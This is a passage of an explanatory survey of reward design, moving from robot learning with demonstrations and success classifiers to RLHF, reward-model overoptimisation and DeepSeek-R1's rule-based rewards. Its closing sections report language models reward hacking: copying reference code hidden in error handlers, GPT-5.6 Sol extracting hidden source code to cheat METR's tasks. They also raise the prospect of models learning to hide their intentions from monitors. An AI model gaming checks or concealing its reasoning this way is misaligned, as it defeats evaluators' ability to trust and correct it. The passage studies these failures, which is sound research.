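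This alternative to reward shaping keeps 100 human demonstrations permanently in the agent's memory, as DQfD does for Atari games. A person recorded them by moving a robot arm by hand, which took 10 to 15 minutes per task. In all four simulated tasks, agents with demonstrations outperformed agents without them, even when the agents without them were trained on the tuned shaped reward. Agents with demonstrations learned nearly as well from the sparse reward as from the shaped one. They usually completed the task in a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrator. One demonstration was enough to learn the clip task, though more helped.

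Vecerik and colleagues then repeated the clip task in two runs on a real arm. The arm learned faster with demonstrations and a sparse reward than with a shaped reward and no demonstrations. Because the runs differed in both the reward and the use of demonstrations, they show that demonstrations can replace shaping on a real robot, but not whether shaping would have helped an arm that already had demonstrations. The sparse reward also relied on measurements, since the engineers gave the robot the socket's position and chose how close counted as inserted.

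### Block stacking and the Q-filter

In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm on a longer task, stacking up to six blocks, using 100 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality. The learner stored the demonstrations and tried to imitate them. It also relabelled the goals of failed attempts, as D-Shape later did.

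Constant imitation would tie the robot to the demonstrator's mistakes. Nair and colleagues therefore added what they call a Q-filter, which applies the imitation loss only where the demonstrator's action still looks better than the robot's own:

loss = sum of ‖π(s) − a_E‖² over demonstrated states where Q(s,a_E) > Q(s,π(s))

Here π(s) is the action the robot would take, and a_E is the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator's action has a Q-value of 0.6 and the robot's has 0.5, the loss pulls the robot towards the demonstrator's action. Once the robot finds an action with a Q-value of 0.7, the loss for that state becomes zero. DQfD's margin loss still applies after the agent finds a better action. The Q-filter relies on the learned Q-values being accurate, and it gave mixed results with taller towers.

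These are the success rates, with a dash where Nair and colleagues reported no result:

| Blocks and reward | Demonstrations with Q-filter | Same, with some restarts from demonstrated states | Imitation alone | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| 3, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% |
| 4, sparse | 1% | 54% | – | – |
| 4, per block | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
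| 5, per block | 49% | 50% | – | – |
| 6, per block | 4% | 32% | – | – |

The sparse reward was 1 only when every block was in place. For taller towers, Nair and colleagues switched to a reward that counted the blocks in place at every time step, which is a simple form of shaping. This led to a familiar problem with shaping in the four-block task, where an agent trained without the imitation loss placed one more block and then stopped.

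Under this reward, an agent with three blocks in place receives 2 per step. Placing the fourth raises this to 3, while knocking one off lowers it to 1. If there is no time for a second try, the attempt is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than half the time, so an unskilled agent does better by stopping. Ng and colleagues had used a similar count, the number of flags collected, but they used it as a potential, so the agent was rewarded for each flag only once. The imitation loss got the robot to keep stacking despite the risk.

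The results for four and five blocks come from two runs per method, and those for six blocks come from one. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Criteria Hindsight Experience Replay* (2019) reports solving a similar set of stacking tasks without demonstrations. Nair and colleagues considered their harder tasks impractical on a physical robot because learning them required so much experience.

### How HIL-SERL learns

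Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to a few hours on real arms. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns from camera images, and the paper later appeared in *Science Robotics*. Luo and colleagues rejected shaped rewards as slow to design, specific to one task and sometimes not feasible at all. Training for a typical task goes as follows:

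1. A person steers the robot through the task and presses a button when it has succeeded. This produces about 200 images of success and 1,000 of anything else in around five minutes.
2. A program trains a classifier on these images. During training, the robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success, and 0 otherwise.
3. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
4. The robot practises. The person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or is about to fail.

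The learning algorithm is off-policy, so it can learn from actions its current policy didn't choose. It draws half of each training batch from the demonstrations and half from the robot's practice. By the end of training to insert a memory card, the robot had collected 32,000 steps of practice. If 20 demonstrations last ten seconds each, they contain 2,000 steps, so each demonstrated step is then sampled about 16 times as often as each practice step.

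The program adds human corrections to both datasets but the robot's own steps only to the practice data. The person intervenes often at first and less as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues advise against repeated long interventions that finish the task, because these make the learned Q-values too high, particularly early in training.

### Hours, success rates and speed

Luo and colleagues trained 12 policies and tested each in 100 trials. All 12 succeeded every time. For most tasks, the comparison was an imitation method that also learned from human corrections, with the same number of episodes and a similar number of corrections. Here are nine of the 12:

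| Task | Training time (hours) | Success with imitation | Seconds per success, imitation | Seconds per success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fit the top panel of a shelf | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fit a car dashboard part | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
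| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Mount a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | – | – |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The imitation policies had an average success rate of 49.7% across all 12 tasks. The Jenga and pan tasks moved too fast for live corrections, so their imitation policies learned from 50 and 200 demonstrations instead, respectively. Success in all 100 trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

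The reward contains no bonus for speed, but discounting makes faster success more valuable. In the memory card task, the robot acts ten times a second with a discount factor of 0.97. At the start of an attempt, success after 8.3 seconds is worth 0.97⁸³ = 0.08, while success after 4.8 seconds is worth 0.23. A robot that imitates people has no such incentive to become faster than they are.

Luo and colleagues also kept the sparse reward but removed some or all of the human input in three tasks. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded in 48% of memory card trials, 100% of pan trials and none of the dashboard trials.

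The study did not train a robot with a shaped reward, so it shows that engineers can manage without one in these tasks, but not how a carefully shaped reward would have compared. Conditions were also narrow. The robot often started with the part already in its gripper, and starting positions varied by only a few centimetres. Each task needed its own training from scratch, and Luo and colleagues did not test the policies in unstructured surroundings.

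### When the success classifier is wrong

The classifiers were 95% to 99% accurate on test images, but their errors can still allow reward hacking, because the robot searches for whatever makes the classifier output success. Suppose a memory card resting crookedly on its slot looks inserted in the wrist-camera images, and the robot can reach that position in one second, ending the episode. With a discount factor of 0.97 per step and ten steps per second, the false success is worth 0.97¹⁰ = 0.74 and a real insertion after 4.8 seconds is worth 0.23, so the optimal policy is to leave the card crooked.

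Overall accuracy can hide this kind of error. If a test set has 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, a classifier with 97% accuracy makes 36 mistakes, and all of them could be false successes. The test images may also miss the odd positions that the robot finds by trial and error, since a person steering it has no reason to go there. Tien and colleagues' reward models had the same weakness.

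The opposite mistake, a missed success, mostly slows learning, because the robot gets no reward for doing the right thing. To reduce both errors, Luo and colleagues recorded extra images of situations that the classifier got wrong. They describe no case of a robot exploiting its classifier. Someone watched the robots during training and could have stepped in if a robot had stopped short of the goal.

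### What people still do

HIL-SERL replaces the shaped reward with other work. Besides labelling images, demonstrating and correcting, a person chose and cropped the camera views for each task. A person also often put the objects back after an attempt, as with the timing belt, the dashboard part and the Jenga tower. In other tasks, a script moved the robot back to the start. The Jenga task had no classifier, and a person judged every attempt. Engineers also built a low-level controller to keep the arm safe while it explored with random movements against fragile parts.

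One hand-written reward term remained, a small penalty each time the robot operated its gripper in tasks that involved grasping. It was meant to discourage needless opening and closing. This penalty is not potential-based, so it could change which policy is best. For example, a large penalty would discourage the robot from letting go of a poorly gripped USB plug and grasping it again, even when it needed to. The penalty was evidently small enough, because the trained robot did regrasp the plug when necessary.

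Later work has kept much of this arrangement. *ReF-HIL* (2026) also starts each task with 20 demonstrations and continues with live corrections made with a 3D mouse, and it uses HIL-SERL as a baseline on five real tasks. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises such systems for applying reinforcement learning to the whole task without separating its stages.

### Practice for large robot policies

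HIL-SERL trains a small network for one task. By 2025, companies were training much larger robot policies on demonstrations of many tasks. One kind, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements. In *π\*0.6*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve such a model after it had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

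RECAP uses the same reward for every task. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The robot receives −1 for every step before the end, then 0 if it succeeded or −C if it failed, where C is a constant. These values are set by hand, but no one has to write reward terms for how to fold a shirt or how close the robot is to finishing.

The constant C has to be large. If a successful attempt takes 200 steps, its return is about −200. With C = 100, a robot that ruins the task after ten steps gets −110, so failing quickly would earn a higher return than succeeding. Knox and Stone raised the same objection to training agents only with punishment.

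A label at the end of an attempt that lasts several minutes says little about which movements helped. RECAP therefore trains a second network, the value function, to predict the remaining return from the camera images. For a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps left. The program then estimates the advantage of an action by looking N steps ahead:

advantage = rewards over the next N steps + predicted value afterwards − predicted value now

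Suppose the network predicts −120, and 50 steps later it predicts −60. The advantage is −50 − 60 + 120 = 10, so the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction. If the second prediction is −100 because the robot has dropped the shirt, the advantage is −30. Without discounting, the advantage is the task reward plus a potential-based bonus, with the predicted value as the potential. The network thus uses labelled attempts to learn a measure of progress that a designer would otherwise have to write.

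The program labels each recorded action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and as negative otherwise. The large model trains on all the data with these labels as an extra input, and when it runs, the program sets that input to positive. Physical Intelligence explains that a policy trained only to copy its own attempts would learn to repeat its mistakes.

RECAP gives every human correction a positive label. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts correct well, although they acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. Nair and colleagues' Q-filter would drop a correction once the robot's own action had a higher estimated value, but RECAP keeps imitating it.

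### What practice added

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. Their main measure was successful completions per hour. Practice more than doubled this rate for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the number of failures, compared with the same model after training on demonstrations of the task. Success rates were above 90% in every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

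Two tests measured the effect of practice without human corrections. In the first, robots folded T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts each, and completions per hour rose by 50%. In the second, people counted a folded T-shirt as correct only if its collar faced up, and each attempt began from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. For box assembly, which did use corrections, completions per hour fell after the first round before doubling after the second.

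When Amin and colleagues trained on the same data with two established reinforcement learning methods, the robots folded far fewer items per hour than with RECAP. More data might therefore explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it. The comparison is between ways of using a learned value function, and none of the robots had a shaped reward, so it doesn't show how RECAP compares with reward shaping. The company also ran all the tests on its own system.

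The robots still depended on people to judge attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. They explored only through random variation in their policy or when a person took over, so they still needed demonstrations to learn a reasonable starting policy.

Physical Intelligence has since turned to finer movements. Its *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the example of aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw quickly and precisely, which the company considers much harder than picking the screwdriver up. A month later, it claimed in *π0.7* (2026) that one general-purpose model matched the company's fine-tuned specialist models on a wide range of tasks. If other groups confirm this, robots may need less separate training for each task.

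### Models that judge success and progress

A model can also do the labeling. *VLAW* (2026) uses human labels of 0 or 1 for real attempts to fine-tune a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, so that it can classify from a video whether the robot completed its instruction. The threshold for success is adjustable. A stricter setting accepts fewer false successes but misses more real ones, the same trade-off as with a HIL-SERL classifier.

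Other models score partial progress. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) surveys this work. A progress score can give the robot feedback before it first succeeds, as a shaped reward does. But if the robot receives the score itself as reward at every step, it may collect more reward by hovering near the goal than by finishing the task. Rewarding only changes in the score, as potential-based shaping does, avoids this problem.

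*Large Reward Models* (2026) uses progress scores to weight the data when fine-tuning a policy. In its real-robot examples, the policy trained only on demonstrations puts a toy giraffe beside a bowl, while the fine-tuned policy puts it inside. These are a few chosen examples, so they show that the method can work but not how often it does.

*RoboReward* (2026) is a more useful test because it compares learned judges with a person. A real arm practised opening a drawer and moving a toy monkey onto a towel, neither of which was in the judges' training data. The arm received either a human reward for success or a score from 1 to 5 at the end of each attempt, given by the RoboReward model or Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The human reward worked best, but the RoboReward model closed much of the gap and led to much better performance than Gemini.

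## Language models: demonstrations, preferences and rule-based rewards

Large language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in vast amounts of text, but this training alone doesn't make them follow instructions. No one has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers have trained these models further using human demonstrations and comparisons of answers. For problems with checkable answers, such as sums and computer programs, a hand-written rule can provide the reward instead.

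### The InstructGPT recipe

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. Training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.
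2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers written by models. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. A reward model learned to predict the preferred answer in each pair, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. The imitating model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

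In the third stage, each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one score. The training objective is

E[r(x,y) − β log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π_RL(z)]

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer and E stands for an average. The first term, r(x,y), is the reward model's score. The second compares the answer's probability under the model in training, π_RL, with its probability under the imitating model, π_SFT. If training has made an answer four times as likely, the penalty is β × log 4 ≈ 1.39β. The average of this logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from π_SFT. The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text z from its original training data. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension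 and translation.

Without the last term, the best policy has a simple form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β)

Suppose the imitating model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. The probability of B rises to 0.23 with β = 1 and to 0.94 with β = 0.2. As β approaches zero, the model gives only the answer with the highest score. The penalty therefore changes the optimal policy, whereas potential-based shaping leaves it unchanged. The change is deliberate, because the reward model is only an estimate of what people want.

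Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons with a model trained only on the demonstrations, so training on rankings improved considerably on imitation alone. When an answer was supposed to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

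Contractors who had provided no training data also preferred InstructGPT, at about the same rate. But the preference data was noisy, as the training contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices of contractors whose rankings were not in their training data. Ouyang and colleagues also asked contractors to put helpfulness first when ranking the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model was trained on somewhat different priorities from those used to judge the result.

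### When a higher score means a worse answer

The penalty for moving away from the imitating model is meant to limit the damage from the reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this damage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and called its score the gold score. They fitted smaller reward models to the large model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

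The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller reward model kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning fitted the formula

gold score = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72 and is back to its starting value of 0 when d = 7.39. For any positive a and b, the whole gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

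Gao and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the language model writes n answers and they keep the one the reward model scores highest. They chose the formula for this method, d(a − bd), using data for up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed that it still worked for 60,000.

Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. If the learned score were the true quality plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves with the same variance, true quality would still rise, half as fast as the learned score. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must have some other structure, or that another effect was involved. The frozen reward models in Atari had failed in a similar way when new agents found loopholes in them.

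More comparisons and larger reward models led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early, limiting how far the model moved from its starting point without improving the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Their gold model gave perfectly consistent labels, unlike InstructGPT's contractors, so the curves may differ with human labels.

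Some methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with them, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. It is also still hard to predict how much extra human data would help. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for the effect of that number.

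### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: a reward from rules

The Chinese company DeepSeek took the opposite approach for problems with checkable answers. A preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and a *Nature* article by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), describe two models. The first, R1-Zero, skipped imitation and learned from two equally weighted, rule-based rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether a maths answer matched a reference or a program passed test cases. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

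For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. The learning algorithm, GRPO, compared each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all 16 answers have the correct format and 4 are right, the right ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all 16 receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

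Although this reward is sparse, R1-Zero earned it without demonstrations. At the start of training, the model already solved 15.6% of problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. If every attempt had this chance of success, 93% of groups would contain at least one correct answer. Luo and colleagues' robots, by contrast, never succeeded without human input.

Much of the difference comes from the earlier training of R1-Zero's base model, which included a great deal of mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages in the training data also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero therefore learned from examples of reasoning, even though it was given no dedicated demonstrations.

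Guo and colleagues avoided training R1-Zero by imitation because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. By the end of training, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems, or 86.7% with a majority vote over many attempts. Its answers also became longer, with more checking and reconsidering. DeepSeek kept a small KL penalty but replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty limited the speed of R1-Zero's changes more than their eventual size.

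The rules did not cover everything users care about. R1-Zero was weak at tasks such as writing, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

### What R1 gained and lost

DeepSeek built a second model, R1, in four stages:

1. The base model imitated thousands of examples of reasoning. Most of their content came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept correct and readable answers, annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.
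2. Reinforcement learning used the rules for R1-Zero plus a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language.
3. The base model imitated about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning examples, mostly answers from the second stage that had passed a check. The rest covered other tasks, such as writing and factual questions.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. It combined the rules and the language reward with learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, which DeepSeek used only in the last 400 steps.

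These are some of the scores that Guo and colleagues report:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1, stage 1 | R1, stage 2 | R1, stage 3 | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, %) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics, %) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, %) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (programming, rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
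| IF-Eval (following instructions, %) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests, %) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests, %) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The first demonstrations greatly improved instruction following, but the stage 1 model trained on them scored much lower than R1-Zero in mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples. The stage 1 model was also trained from the base model without reinforcement learning, so its lower score doesn't show how demonstrations would have affected R1-Zero.

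Stage 2 is a fairer comparison because both models had by then been trained with rule-based rewards. R1 was still far better than R1-Zero at following instructions and had a higher programming rating, but it scored 4 points lower on AIME, 5 lower on GPQA and 14 lower on CNMO. The final R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA and CNMO. This fits the suspicion that imitation limits what a model discovers, but R1 also had the language reward and a different training schedule, and the table can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of imitation.

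DeepSeek tested the language reward separately, on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without it, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept language consistency stable, left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people found the output easier to read.

The language reward is a hand-written bonus with no guarantee of policy invariance, and it can have more influence than its size suggests. Suppose all 16 answers to a question are wrong but correctly formatted, and half are entirely in the target language while the other half are only 90% in it. Their rewards differ by just 0.1, but after division by the standard deviation their advantages are +1 and −1. Without the language term, a group split evenly between right and wrong answers would get the same advantages, +1 for the right answers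 and −1 for the wrong ones.

In the last stage, the largest gains were on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where scores rose by about 25 and 17 points. These gains are weaker evidence of human preference than they seem. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, compared the 66,000 pairs of answers behind the helpfulness reward, using Arena-Hard's own prompt format. Another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged the answers in both tests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fitting the answers to language models' judgements.

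The prompt instructed DeepSeek-V3 to look for mistakes and then assess whether each answer was helpful, relevant and concise. This resembles a rubric-based reward, in which a language model scores answers against a written list of criteria. Someone still has to write the list, which brings back some manual reward design, and the grader can make mistakes.

### Why DeepSeek limited its learned rewards

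DeepSeek used no learned reward model for its reasoning tasks because it had found such models vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have required more compute and complicated training.

The same problem appeared with the helpfulness reward. In one training run that *DeepSeek-R1* describes, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. This resembles Gao and colleagues' curves, except that programming ability isn't a direct measure of helpfulness. DeepSeek limited the learned rewards to the last 400 steps, citing the risk of reward hacking.

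DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps, which would have given the model feedback before it reached an answer, much as shaping does. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes its reasons for giving up: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, and a learned reward for steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking". One company's experience is not enough to establish that reward hacking is inevitable.

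For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, DeepSeek relied on supervised examples checked or written by people, and did only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. This approach limits how much the model can exploit a faulty reward. But DeepSeek didn't compare it with longer training or other amounts of human data, so the experiment doesn't show how much the examples helped prevent exploitation.

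### Learning a reward from demonstrations

InstructGPT used demonstrations for imitation and rankings to train the reward model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) questions this division and presents AIHF, a method that learns a reward and a policy together by searching for the pair that makes both the demonstrations and the preferences most probable. LEOPARD similarly fits one reward model to both kinds of input.

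Other recent methods need no preferences at all. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) first trains a model to imitate demonstrations and then uses this reward:

reward = log(π_SFT(y|x) / π_base(y|x))

where π_base is the model before imitation. An answer that imitation made ten times as likely gets a reward of 2.3. This follows the logic of the InstructGPT penalty in reverse. If imitation had produced the best policy for some unknown reward with a KL penalty, the logarithm would recover that reward, up to its scale and a constant for each prompt. The model can then practise on prompts that have no demonstrations. But the reward contains no new human judgements, so on those prompts it depends on how well the model has generalised from the old ones.

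In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) instead learn an explicit reward from a small set of features of each answer. Their method, PARED, trains a simple classifier to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers and rewards the model for answers that look more like the demonstrations. They report improvements both with and without a separate imitation stage. A reward with so few features is easier for a person to inspect than a large neural network. However, the classifier learns whatever distinguishes the demonstrations, which may not be what makes them good. The feeding robot's reward model failed similarly when it learned to reward moving the spoon back.

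### Exploiting a rule instead of solving the task

Hand-written rules are also open to reward hacking. *Kevin* (2025) trained language models to write kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. Smaller models often copied the reference program they were supposed to replace, sometimes hiding it inside error-handling code. Failed attempts received no reward, so the copies were probably the only programs with a positive one. Dividing each answer's advantage (its reward minus the group average) by the group's standard deviation made this worse. If one answer in a group of 16 receives 1 and the rest receive 0, the division raises its advantage from 0.94 to 3.87.

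The researchers switched to a more capable starting model, which could more often earn reward by doing the task as intended. It still rewrote only the easy operations and relied on the existing library for the ones most worth speeding up. The researchers then added a stricter rule that gave zero reward to any answer using the library's standard operations. Both fixes were engineering changes that required no new demonstrations or preferences.

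Cheating can also distort measurements of finished models. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. It counted exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software setup.

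| How METR counted detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these estimates robust and noted that the wording of the instructions and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges instances of cheating in its system card.

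A reward for passing tests would encourage behaviour like the model's, but METR evaluated the finished model and didn't trace the behaviour to a particular reward. Its result therefore can't show whether more demonstrations or preferences would have prevented the cheating.

### Whether human data reduces cheating

*Countdown-Code* (2026) studied the question more directly by measuring cheating in the base models, again after imitation, and again after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Some models learned to cheat when they went straight to reinforcement learning, and some did so after an imitation stage, so imitation does not guarantee that a model will avoid reward hacking. Cheating also carried over to other programming problems, though it was less common on harder ones. *SpecBench* (2026), a study of long coding tasks, cites several similar tests.

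The evidence that human data helps is stronger for problems that people can see in an answer than for reward exploitation. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3, and R1's first demonstrations made it much better at following instructions. Neither result shows that a model became less likely to exploit its reward. Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that more preference data can delay over-optimisation, but the experiments used preferences from a model rather than people and didn't test cheating on programming tasks.

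Preferences can discourage cheating only if the judge notices it. Someone who sees just the finished program may prefer one that passes every test only because it contains copied answers. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward had a similar limitation because it was based only on the final summary. DeepSeek deliberately excluded the reasoning to interfere less with how the model reasons.

Showing the judge the model's reasoning creates a different risk, because the model may learn to hide its intentions. METR therefore approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. METR also found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to detect and report it. If a future model misbehaved much less visibly, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.
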